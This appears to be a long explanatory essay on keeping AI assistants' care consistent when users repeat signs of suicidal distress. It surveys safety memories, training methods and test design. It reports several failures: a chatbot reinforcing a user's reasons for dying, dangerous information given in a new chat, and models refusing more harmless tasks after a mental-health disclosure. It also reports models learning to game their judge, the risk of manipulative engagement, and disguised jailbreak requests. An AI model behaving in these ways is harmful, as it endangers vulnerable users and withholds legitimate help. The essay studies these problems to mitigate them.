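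Care is most constant when the assistant has no memory of past conversations, but by a user's thirtieth new chat it may be recommending a crisis line she has already turned down twenty-nine times. It also can't tell that she used to send the same message once a month and now sends it every night. The missing history may matter most when the new conversation contains no distress signal. If she asks a factual question that would be harmless from almost anyone else, the assistant has no reason to hold back the answer and ask how she is, as it might if it had a record of last night's conversation.

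### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs, to deal with this problem. A model OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time, which the announcement doesn't specify.

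The summaries are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which might record that a user is vegetarian. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that turning memory off does not stop the summaries' limited use for safety. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* gives the same warning about temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history. So users apparently can't stop ChatGPT from drawing on an earlier suicidal crisis.

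OpenAI measured the update's effect using difficult simulated conversations in which the risk became clear only over time. It reported how much more often the model gave the intended safe response afterward.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These appear to be relative gains, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. The next table shows the effect of a 39% gain on two invented starting rates.

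| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Unsafe responses before | Unsafe responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.8% | 80% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 97.3% | 30% | 2.7% |

The same headline figure is consistent with both cases, but the update prevents about a tenth of the failures in the first and about nine-tenths in the second. In the first case, ChatGPT still fails most of the time.

A 39% gain on a success rate above 72% would exceed 100%, so the older version must have failed at least 28% of these tests. (If OpenAI meant percentage points, it failed at least 39%.) The tests were designed to be hard, so ChatGPT presumably failed less often in ordinary use. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully, so the gain doesn't show how much the summaries contributed.

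Most of the safe responses OpenAI describes are cautious, such as calming the situation, refusing details or suggesting something safer. They cover withholding dangerous help better than they cover the other parts of care, so a model could pass by refusing the student's question without asking how her week had been.

### When the note is wrong

OpenAI also graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality, and the company concluded that they were generally accurate. But the average factuality score doesn't show how serious the errors were. A 4.34 could come from small errors in most summaries or, if the scale starts at 1, from perfect scores for about five in six summaries and the lowest score for the rest.

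A man might ask ChatGPT how to support his suicidal brother. If the summary of that conversation records the man himself as suicidal, ChatGPT may become guarded about his later questions, and he won't know why. Attributing a suicidal man's thoughts to his brother is more dangerous, because ChatGPT may misread the next thing the man writes about those thoughts.

He could notice and correct the misunderstanding within a single conversation. The OpenAI help page explains how to review and correct ordinary memories, but it describes no way to do so for safety summaries. An error in a summary could affect every conversation until the summary expires.

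### What other companies carry over

Anthropic's default is nearly the opposite. According to *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not store health or other sensitive topics unless the user turns that on. A notice then appears each time Claude saves something sensitive, and the user can read, edit or delete what was saved. The example in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* is a gluten allergy, but the setting presumably also applies to a history of suicidal thoughts.

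Anthropic runs a classifier that scans the active conversation for signs of crisis and triggers a banner with crisis services. The company's published protocol for suicide and self-harm describes detection and referral but no separate safety memory.

Testers for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, used Claude in January and February 2026 through accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that, within a conversation, Claude tended to take earlier distress into account when a later question looked innocent. In a new conversation, it could give out dangerous information that it had refused in the previous one, even with memory on. The testers published examples but no failure rate, and Anthropic has since changed how memory works. However, the default of not storing health topics would do nothing to close this gap between conversations.

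Common Sense Media also pointed out that a teenager who deletes what Claude has stored may get less cautious answers. Letting people delete their records is good for privacy, but a person in crisis can delete the information that would make Claude cautious.

Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write in *An update on our mental health work* that once Google's Gemini recognises a possible crisis, the option to contact a crisis service stays available until the conversation ends. They don't mention the next conversation. Gemini can also use a person's email and photos if they connect them. Woodward (2026) writes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini tries to avoid proactive assumptions about health but will discuss the subject if asked. An assistant that followed this rule after a crisis would probably wait for the user to bring it up.

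Companion apps are meant for long relationships, so they could collect many disclosures of distress. In the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), testers talked to five of the most-used therapist characters on Character.AI and found weak guardrails and insufficient privacy protections. When an app has both problems, storing a user's disclosures would put their privacy at risk and be unlikely to improve their care.

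### Remembering without following up

Even an assistant with a good memory may make little use of it. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied how an assistant behaved after a user's crisis. The assistant was Gemma 4 31B, with a memory system modelled on those of commercial chatbots. They built simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 people, and each simulated user had 60 conversations with the assistant. Halfway through, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. In one version the user never mentioned the crisis again, and in another the user returned to it one to three times. Three clinicians helped define good support.

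The assistant did something clearly unhelpful in only 1.8% of the sessions the researchers assessed, but it far more often omitted support that the clinicians expected. After a suicidal crisis, that support was missing in 59% of sessions if the user never returned to the subject and 31% if they did. For anxiety, the figures were 83% and 67%. The most common omissions were failing to follow up and failing to work out next steps with the user.

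The lower figures don't necessarily mean that the assistant used its memory better when the user raised the crisis again. In about half of the returns, the script had the user ask for a next step, which makes a plan hard to leave out. The study does show that storing information about a crisis doesn't guarantee a follow-up, but it can't show how much the memory helped, because Min and colleagues didn't test the assistant without it.

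The assistant's advice was also often mistimed. When the user never mentioned the crisis again, about 21% of its recommendations came too early, such as those about long-term care for someone who still needed immediate support. Among users who did mention it again, those whose recovery had stalled got early advice most often (18%, compared with 10% for those who were recovering). But after an anxiety crisis that the user didn't mention again, 42% of the advice came too late for a user who was ready to move on. Concern that carries over can therefore last too long, and the assistant can't tell when to ease it from a note that records only the crisis.

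The clinicians' standard conflicts with the rule of waiting for the user to raise a health matter. An assistant that opens the student's interview practice by asking about last week might seem intrusive. But the hospital staff in Motto and Bostrom's trial also wrote to people who hadn't asked to hear from them. An assistant could be as undemanding as their letters by asking once and dropping the subject if the student wants to get on with the interview.

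### One user's summaries

A summary can also carry over the wrong part of a conversation. In 2025 someone published a first-person account of using a commercial chatbot during a suicidal crisis. For several days, by this account, the chatbot argued against the person's reasons for dying and suggested a therapist. When the conversation reached its length limit, the person had the chatbot write summaries and took them into a new chat. There, the chatbot reinforced those reasons. The person eventually drew back, partly because the decision no longer felt like their own.

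This is a single report. The person kept no record of the chats and did not name the chatbot, so nobody can check what the summaries contained. The person attributes the difference to the summaries, which they say preserved the reasoning but lost the nuance of the earlier dialogue. That is plausible, since a summary of someone's views can easily leave out the replies to them. Chance could also explain the difference.

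OpenAI's safety summaries record danger, which should make a model more careful. The account is more relevant to the general-purpose summaries that software writes when a conversation grows too long than to them, because a general-purpose summary could keep a user's argument and omit the assistant's concern without anyone choosing that.

### Privacy and disclosure

People who have to explain themselves repeatedly often welcome an assistant that remembers. In interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), seven disabled users were relieved that an assistant remembered their disability from earlier conversations. One did not want to keep reminding ChatGPT that they couldn't see. Describing a suicidal crisis again in every new chat is presumably even harder.

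Assistants also brought up information where it didn't belong for some people in the study. One asked Gemini about a restaurant for dinner with a friend, and Gemini objected because of a diet the participant had discussed with it elsewhere. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a participant with a mental health disorder liked the assistant's memory but wanted to choose what it kept. Safety summaries remove that choice for the information many people would most want to control.

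People also have practical reasons to worry about who might learn of a crisis. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) note that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospital treatment. They also note that AI systems lack protections equivalent to American medical privacy law, and that users often can't tell how long a company keeps what they write. OpenAI lets trained staff read some flagged conversations. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, says that reviewers may consider patterns of behaviour over time. The company notifies the police of imminent, credible threats to other people. In August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, but someone deciding whether to mention suicide may not know that.

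A lasting record could do more harm than good if it makes people stop disclosing their distress. Someone who confides only in a chatbot, as Sophie Rottenberg did, might then tell nobody, and the chatbot would have no chance to respond.

However, in the closest experiment, *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), simulated users revealed about 50% more in the later turns of a conversation when the assistant had memory. There was no difference in the first session or in users' opening messages; the difference appeared only after the assistant had replied, often by mentioning something from an earlier session. Simulated users don't risk losing a job or being hospitalized, so the result is weak evidence about whether real people would hold back. It also means that memory can lead people to share more ordinary personal details than they intended.

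### Colder treatment of harmless requests

A note about a crisis could make an assistant less useful for other tasks. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave AI agents 176 harmless tasks from a benchmark that pairs each with a malicious one. Some versions began with a few lines about the user's job and hobbies, and others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The table gives the share of harmless tasks that each of three models refused.

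| Model | No personal details | Job and hobbies | Job, hobbies and a mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

More than half of the rise in Opus's refusals came from mentioning the job and hobbies. Adding the sentence about mental health led it to refuse about 14 more tasks out of 176. The effect was smaller in the other two models, and across the whole study it was often too small to be statistically reliable. In a smaller check, mentioning a physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect. A model might treat the mental health sentence as a sign of vulnerability and tighten its safeguards, so Yildirim doesn't claim that stigma is the cause.

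These models are about a year old, and none of the tasks followed a crisis. OpenAI's own test is closer to the question. In everyday chats, it found no meaningful preference between replies written with safety summaries and those written without. That is reassuring, although OpenAI published no figures for it.

Concern can also affect later replies without causing a refusal. In one conversation in *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks while working on a project, then wrote several practical messages about schedules and requirements. When the user needed to find the marking criteria, the model added advice on what to do if the search set off another attack. In a matching conversation without the disclosure, it gave only scheduling advice. Some people might find this thoughtful, while others might regret having mentioned the attacks. The effect of such disclosures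 weakened over later turns, but this would be harder to achieve if a stored note reintroduced them in every new chat.

A label can also mislead an assistant about the person's health. *MemEvoBench* (2026) uses the term "historical label fixation" for treating an early impression as a settled diagnosis. In its example, the assistant has a record of a user's anxiety. The user now sleeps little without feeling tired, has bursts of fast talking and productivity, and then crashes. These can be signs of bipolar disorder, but the assistant keeps offering coping strategies for anxiety. The scenario is invented, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

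### Flags in medical records

Hospitals have long put warnings in patients' records and have found both benefits and harms. In 1989 David Drummond and colleagues reported on an American veterans' hospital that flagged the records of patients with a history of violence, so that staff could prepare for their visits. Violent incidents involving those patients fell by more than 90%. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because the hospital chose patients after an unusually bad period. Still, the flag gave staff useful information and instructions on what to do.

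The US Department of Veterans Affairs has used a similar flag for high suicide risk since 2008. It comes with a safety plan and more frequent appointments, and staff must review it at least every 90 days. In 2018 Berg and colleagues found that veterans with substance use disorders used more mental health care after staff flagged them. Staff tend to add the flag just after a crisis, when care would increase anyway, so the finding doesn't show that the flag prevents suicides.

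The clearest evidence of harm concerns the wording of notes. Anna Goddu and colleagues gave 413 medical students and junior doctors one of two notes about an imaginary man with sickle cell disease, a painful inherited blood disorder. Both notes contained the same medical information, but one used stigmatising language. Those who read that version thought worse of him and chose less aggressive treatment for his pain. A language model also works from the wording of any notes it receives, but it may not respond as the students and doctors did.

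For the student, a note might record that on 3 May she wrote that some nights it would be easier not to be here, that she was not in immediate danger, and that she dislikes phone calls. That is more useful than the label "suicidal user" and easier to correct if it's wrong. The assistant could use the note to ask a better question or to withhold something dangerous, while helping with the interview as it would help anyone else. The company could let her read the note and add a correction, but not erase it immediately, which would address part of the problem that Common Sense Media found.

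Such a note should also expire. In 2017 Daniel Chung and colleagues pooled studies of suicide among people who had left psychiatric hospitals. The suicide rate was 1,132 per 100,000 person-years in studies that followed people for up to three months, and 494 in studies that followed them for one to five years. The second figure includes the first months after discharge, so the later rate was probably even lower. Most people who write to a chatbot have never been in a psychiatric hospital, so these rates don't apply to them directly, but the pattern supports remembering a recent crisis more readily than an old one. Some risk remains after the first months, so new signals would be a reason to keep a note longer. Once the note expires, the assistant will treat her next message as a first disclosure, and it should still ask whether she is safe.

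## How constant care could be trained

As of early December 2026, no published method appears to train a model specifically to keep its care constant when someone repeats a distress signal. The closest methods were developed for other problems, such as users persuading a model to agree with a wrong answer. They are difficult to adapt because what a distressed person wrote earlier often should affect the reply.

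### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a prompt with irrelevant additions as it would answer the same prompt without them. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) started with dangerous requests that a model refused when they were plain but answered when they were disguised. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on example replies) to answer each disguised request with its own refusal of the plain version.

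Training Gemini 2.5 Flash this way cut the success rate of disguised requests in one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. A second version of the method, which matched the model's activations on the two prompts instead of its words, had milder effects. Averaged over two benchmarks, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time with the second version and 5.7% with the first, but the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests with the second version, compared with 75.5% with the first.

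For the student with the job application, the plain prompt would be her remark at the start of a new chat, and the additions would be the forty turns that came before the remark in the original chat. If those turns are only about the application, they have no bearing on whether she is safe, so it makes sense to train the model to respond as fully as it would at depth 0.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, did something similar with models that listen and speak at the same time. One model's conversation quality fell from 4.90 to 1.08 out of 5 within ten minutes. The researchers trained each model to match the predictions of an unchanged copy of itself. The copy restarted every few minutes with a summary of the conversation so far, while the model in training processed the whole conversation without a break.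 This reduced the decline in ten-minute sessions, the length used in training. In twenty-minute sessions, the models still broke down unless the researchers also compressed the older parts of the conversation.

### Why the first reply is the wrong target

Earlier turns are relevant if the student said in them that she had stopped sleeping and would not call a crisis line. A model that copied its first reply word for word would give her the same phone number again, and would also learn to disregard what she had written.

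Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that kind of side effect in two small models. They used four consistency methods to train the models to resist a user's hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. Afterwards, correct hints had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The training also usually worked much less well when the hint came after the answer options, whereas in training it had come before them. The easiest way for a model to give the same answer with and without some text is to ignore the text, and this applies to disclosures of distress as well as to hints, though the two are very different.

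The closest experiment on repetition is in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), where a user rejected a model's answers for up to 20 turns, until its replies sounded frustrated. Training on the model's calm first replies, edited to suit the tone of the conversation, nearly eliminated the frustrated tone. Methods that matched the model's internal states made the problem worse.

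A better target would take account of everything the person has written. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems that a user reveals piece by piece. The teacher, an unchanged copy of the model, received all the user's information in one prompt, without the model's earlier replies. The model in training answered from the real conversation. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, whereas the untrained model reached only 72.8% when it was reset before answering.

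This method could suit distress, because chatbots recognised suicide risk more often when Liu and colleagues put all the messages in one prompt. The chatbots also raised more false alarms, which training would copy. Lin and colleagues trained only the final answer, after the user had supplied everything. A conversation about distress has no point at which the user has clearly supplied everything, so the teacher would have to assess every reply using only the messages sent so far. Removing the assistant's replies could also make the person's messages ambiguous, since "no" might mean that she has no plan to hurt herself or that she is not safe tonight.

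Consistency training also preserves the faults of a model's first replies. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven methods on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced cheating on tasks but increased sycophancy. Likewise, a model that rarely asks about safety in its first reply could learn to ask just as rarely in later ones.

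### Matching behaviour instead of words

Rate matching aims to make a behaviour equally common across versions of a prompt while letting the wording vary freely, so the model doesn't have to copy whole replies. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 replies to each version of a prompt and counted how many showed a chosen behaviour. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely, to bring the rates for the two versions together.

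Only one test in their comparison had more than one turn. On that test, training on whole replies made one model more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. Rate matching made the same model less susceptible, on average, to the kinds of bias it had not been trained on.

Rate matching could be applied to how often a model asks about safety. If the model asked in 90% of first replies and 60% of late ones, rate matching would raise the late rate. But if the late rate were 97%, rate matching would lower it, which conflicts with letting concern rise as distress signals repeat.

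### A one-sided objective

Penalising only the drops would remove that conflict. The following formula is a sketch, not a published method:

penalty = Σ wᵢ × max(0, cᵢ(0) − cᵢ(k))

Here cᵢ(0) is the score, from 0 to 1, for one part of care when the distress signal is the first message. cᵢ(k) is the score for the same part at depth k, and wᵢ is that part's weight. The formula adds up the drops and counts any rise as zero.

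The table applies it to the student, with invented scores and every weight set to 1. It has no score for withholding dangerous help because she didn't ask for anything dangerous.

| Part of care | First reply | Brief late reply | Fuller late reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the signal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Expressing concern | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Asking about safety | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Inviting her to go on | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
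| Referring to outside help | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Penalty** | | **1.6** | **0** |

The fuller reply might mention her earlier remark and suggest a text service instead of a phone line. The formula doesn't penalise the new wording, because it scores only how well the reply provides each part of care. It doesn't penalise the extra attention either, whereas a two-sided formula that added up all the differences would penalise the reply by 0.5.

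Scoring each part separately also prevents a reply from making up for a missing safety question by listing more crisis lines. Rein and colleagues found that doing well on one part doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

A model could reduce the formula's penalty by making its first replies worse, so developers should record the first scores before training starts and keep them unchanged. If those scores are already poor, clinicians should set a minimum for each part and use either the minimum or the first score, whichever is higher.

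Random variation between replies can also look like a drop in care. Suppose a model asks about safety 80% of the time at every depth. If developers compare one early reply with one late reply, then in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2) the early reply will include the question and the late one will omit it. Developers need to average many replies at each depth before comparing the averages.

Some drops are justified, for example if the student has written that her sister is on the way, so the comparison should use only conversations where nothing has happened to reduce her need. The formula also sets no upper limit on concern, so a model could urge everyone to call an ambulance without penalty. The formula needs a separate penalty for false alarms, like the one in the *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scoring guide for replies that assume a crisis where there is none.

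Even then, a model might learn to end every reply with the same safety question. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of replies may encourage such stock phrases. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way tended to memorise surface forms. In the paper's alternative method, the model writes its own reply, and an unchanged copy of the model scores each word after reading the clean prompt. Models adopted a user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.1% after training with the new method.

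Han and colleagues also used their method to teach models to volunteer safety warnings, by giving the relevant fact to the copy but not to the model in training. Developers could similarly give only the copy a reminder to ask about safety, so that the model in training learns to act as if it had just been reminded.

### Practice with simulated users

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for how it handles a whole conversation. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to interview simulated psychiatric patients. The patients changed mood during the interview and held back important facts until the model earned their trust and asked the right questions. A larger Google model scored each interview at the end, with heavy penalties for safety failures.

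In 256 scenarios designed to provoke mistakes, the original model failed to send a patient in acute danger to urgent care 30.5% of the time. Training reduced this to 12.9% and missed warning signs from 10.9% to 6.2%. When psychiatrists played the patients, other psychiatrists rated the trained model's interview higher in 46 of 60 pairs. The trained model took a median of 60 turns in these interviews, compared with 8 for the original model, so training can teach a model to keep asking questions for much longer.

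But in these interviews a model may need to ask each question only once. A score given at the end might not distinguish a model that asked about safety after every distress signal from one that asked only after the first. Training constant care would require a simulated user that expresses distress several times and a judge that scores the model's reply each time.

The average gain also looked larger with simulated patients (0.34) than with psychiatrists playing patients (0.21), with the same judge scoring both. In a separate set of simulated interviews, the average gain fell from 0.27 to 0.17 when an OpenAI model replaced the Google model as judge. Some of what the model learned may therefore have been how to score well with its particular judge.

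Schmidgall and colleagues warn that a model trained with reinforcement learning could learn manipulative ways to get guarded patients to open up. Training for constant care could carry a similar risk, because rewarding a model for inviting someone to go on could teach it to keep a lonely user talking. Developers could reduce that risk by rewarding only one invitation per distress signal and not rewarding longer conversations.

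Simulated users also have to stay in character. If the simulated student seems happier by the forty-first turn only because the model playing the part has drifted, a less concerned reply may be correct. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train simulated users to be more consistent. To make them more varied, *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 516 psychotherapy cases and models how psychological factors affect one another.

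### Training on longer conversations

If training on short exchanges contributes to the decline, training on longer ones should help. *CounselPlex* (2026) trained a spoken counselling model on mostly short examples and changed the position numbers attached to the words, so that the model treated some examples as if they came later in a conversation. Quality then held up better over the first 30 turns, but later turns remained weaker.

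Extra consistency training may add little to fine-tuning. In *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026), fine-tuning on conversation histories improved a model's answers to open questions by 3.4 percentage points, and adding a consistency penalty did not clearly improve them further. This result comes from a single run of one model, on a task unrelated to distress.

Developers can also train models on real crisis counselling conversations. *CARE* (2026) fine-tuned a model on full conversation histories in Hebrew and Arabic, which made its replies more like those of professional counsellors. But if the counsellors wrote less to people who kept raising the same problem, a model could learn that habit from them.

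OpenAI describes its training only in general terms. It writes detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, outside experts review them, and clinicians write ideal replies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. Its published comparison of long conversations covered requests for dangerous instructions, so it is evidence about withholding help but not about safety questions or invitations.

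In May 2026, OpenAI added that it trains ChatGPT to become more cautious as warning signs build up, which is close to rising concern. OpenAI did not explain in either announcement how it scores replies during training, so it is unclear whether a reply late in a conversation counts as a failure if it omits a safety question.

### Safeguards outside the model

Without changing the model's parameters, a company can also add safeguards around it or limit how far its activations drift along the assistant axis. Restating the instructions at intervals is simple and can recover much of the lost ability to detect distress. But a reminder sent every ten turns, whatever the subject, may lead the model to offer crisis lines to people who only want help with a spreadsheet. Software could send the reminder only after signs of distress, but it would need a way to detect them.

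A separate classifier that assesses each message on its own would treat the student's remark the same way in the third turn and the forty-first. But it also could not connect the remark with her lost sleep or cancelled weekend.

False alarms are another problem. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag about 10,000, or about 22 false alarms for every correct flag. If every flag triggered a crisis line, most would appear where they weren't needed. False alarms would matter much less if a flag only made a second model check the conversation.

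Other classifiers check the assistant's replies. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as AI companions, with simulated users who tried to provoke harmful behaviour. The share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. The researchers then trained a classifier on the failures, using the text before the first harmful reply in each conversation as a safe example and the text up to and including that reply as an unsafe one. The classifier's average F1 score across categories was 68 out of 100, about 31 points higher than a general safety classifier's, but it still made many errors.

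A classifier that looks for harmful text also can't detect when the model has failed to ask a question it should have asked. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore recommend checklists that the model must complete before a conversation ends, along with monitors that look for warning signs the model has not explored. Ordinary chats have no clear end, so a checklist for each distress signal would work better. But if the model learned to tick off the items mechanically, the checklist could lead to new stock phrases.

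Routing hands the conversation to another model, as OpenAI does with some sensitive conversations. If the second model receives the whole conversation, it may copy the first model's weak replies. When Lin and colleagues inserted a wrong solution as the assistant's earlier reply, an untrained model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 90% to 33%. Passing on only the user's messages would prevent such copying but could make some of those messages ambiguous.

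The student may also notice that the assistant's manner changes right after she mentions not wanting to be here, and feel rejected. The second model could make that less likely by first acknowledging what she has written and then asking whether she is safe.

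## How constant care could be tested

No published experiment, including those by Kalinich, Judd and Nepal and their colleagues, appears to separate the effect of repeating a distress signal from the effect of a long conversation. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, because researchers can write the whole conversation before the message they want the model to answer.

### Separating repetition from length

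Suppose every test conversation ends with the student saying that some nights it would be easier not to be here. The researchers vary how many similar remarks she has already made (0, 1, 4 or 9) and how long the conversation is (50, 100 or 200 turns), testing all 12 combinations. In a thirteenth condition, she opens the conversation with the remark, so the researchers can compare the assistant's later replies with a first reply.

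The rest of each conversation is neutral filler, such as advice on cover letters or spreadsheets. The same topics should appear equally often in every condition, because the kind of text before a distress signal can affect the reply. Conversations with nine earlier distress remarks contain less filler than the others, because the remarks and their replies take up 18 turns. To check whether this difference matters, the researchers could add a control in which the student makes nine complaints about a font instead of the distress remarks. If care falls just as far after the font complaints, repeated distress is probably not the cause.

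The gap between the final remark and the one before it should always be the same, say 20 turns. If remarks were spread evenly, the gap would be shorter in a conversation with nine of them than in one with fewer, and the researchers could mistake an effect of recency for an effect of repetition.

The wording should vary, since a model might treat ten identical sentences as a software fault. Clinicians could write several dozen versions of the remark and check that they all express the same degree of danger. Each version should appear equally often as the final message in every condition. Otherwise, the model might seem to have become more attentive only because the bluntest versions happened to come last in the conversations that had nine earlier remarks.

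The researchers also have to decide who writes the assistant's earlier replies. If they write good replies themselves and give every model the same ones, they isolate the effect of the student's repetition. If each model writes its own, the result will also reflect any tendency to copy its earlier omissions, as it would in ordinary use. Running both versions would help show how much of a decline comes from copying.

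Scorers then check the final reply for each part of care separately. For referrals, they should also record whether the reply repeats an earlier suggestion or makes a new one. The student asks for nothing dangerous, so testing whether the model withholds dangerous help requires a second set of conversations that end with a request for it.

### Reading the result

For each part of care, a logistic regression can estimate both effects at once:

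log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁L + β₂R + β₃LR

p is the probability that the final reply includes that part, so the left side is the log odds. L is the number of times the length has doubled from 50 turns (0, 1 or 2), and R is the number of earlier remarks. β₀ is the log odds at 50 turns with no earlier remarks. β₁ is the effect of doubling the length when there are no earlier remarks, and β₂ is the effect of each earlier remark at 50 turns. β₃ measures how the effect of repetition changes as the conversation gets longer.

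Suppose a model asks about safety 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1) after 50 turns with no earlier remark. If β₂ is −0.083, each earlier remark multiplies the odds by about 0.92. After nine remarks, the odds are about 9 to 1, so the model asks 90% of the time. A β₁ of −0.37 would produce the same fall between 50 and 200 turns without any repetition.

The table shows how to read the main combinations when β₃ is close to zero.

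| β₁ (length) | β₂ (repetition) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | About 0 | This part of care stays constant |
| Negative | About 0 | Length weakens it, but repetition does no further damage |
| About 0 | Negative | Repetition itself weakens it |
| Negative | Positive | Repetition strengthens it and may hide the damage from length |

A negative β₂ for safety questions is a defect. For repeated referrals, it may only mean that the model replaced a crisis line the student turned down with something better, so scorers need to record new suggestions separately. On the rising concern view, β₂ should be positive for safety questions, although a model that already asks them 95% of the time has little room to improve.

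The regression assumes that every earlier remark changes the log odds by the same amount. But the second remark might make a model more attentive and the ninth less attentive, and the two effects could cancel out. Researchers should look at the rates in all 12 conditions before relying on the coefficients.

### How many conversations

A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed in each condition to detect a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂:

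n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430.

| Fall to detect | Conversations per condition |
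|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | about 140 |
| 95% to 90% | about 430 |
| 95% to 92% | about 1,050 |
| 95% to 94% | about 8,100 |

The experiment needs 5,160 conversations per model, with 430 in each of the 12 conditions. That total is modest by the standards of Kalinich and colleagues' study.

These figures assume independent conversations, but 430 replies to one script are not independent. Suppose each condition had its own 43 scripts, each used ten times, and replies to the same script had a correlation of 0.1. The researchers would then need about 820 conversations per condition instead of 430. Using the same scripts in every condition avoids most of this problem, because differences between scripts affect all the conditions equally.

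A small experiment would probably miss a fall in care, so failing to find one doesn't prove that care is constant. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a fall would matter, then check whether the results rule it out. If two conditions had 430 conversations each, and the model's replies included a question about safety in 95% of the conversations in each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about three percentage points either way. That would rule out a five-point fall but not a two-point one.

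Testing five parts of care in six models produces 30 comparisons, so even if nothing changed, one or two would probably appear significant by chance. The researchers should therefore name the most important comparison in advance.

### Why severity has to stay fixed

If the student's final remark were more alarming in the conversations with nine earlier remarks, β₂ would include the effect of severity as well as repetition. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading that can be. It expanded 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 simulated scenarios involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. In each scenario, the user's messages showed a crisis worsening over three to five stages. A model judge decided whether each reply made further harm less likely, more likely or neither. The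 table shows the share that made it less likely.

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.4% | 93.0% | 92.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 67.8% | 51.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.9% | 48.5% | 21.8% |
| Euryale 70B | 26.0% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

Three of the four models did much worse at stage 5, the most extreme, but only Euryale clearly did worse there than in the homicide scenarios overall. Those were the only scenarios with a fifth stage, and homicide was among the hardest subjects throughout. Euryale's replies were harmful 77.4% of the time across all stages of the homicide scenarios and 86.5% of the time at stage 5. Gemma's replies were helpful 37.8% of the time across all stages and 51.1% at stage 5, while Llama's were helpful 23.6% and 21.8% of the time.

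Up to stage 4, the models generally did better as the crisis became more explicit. But with each stage, the conversation also grew longer and the user had written more about the same trouble. The clearer signals could have hidden a decline in how well a model handled long conversations. Holding severity fixed prevents this. Researchers could then repeat the whole experiment with a more serious remark to learn whether severity changes the effect of repetition.

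### What existing tests can show

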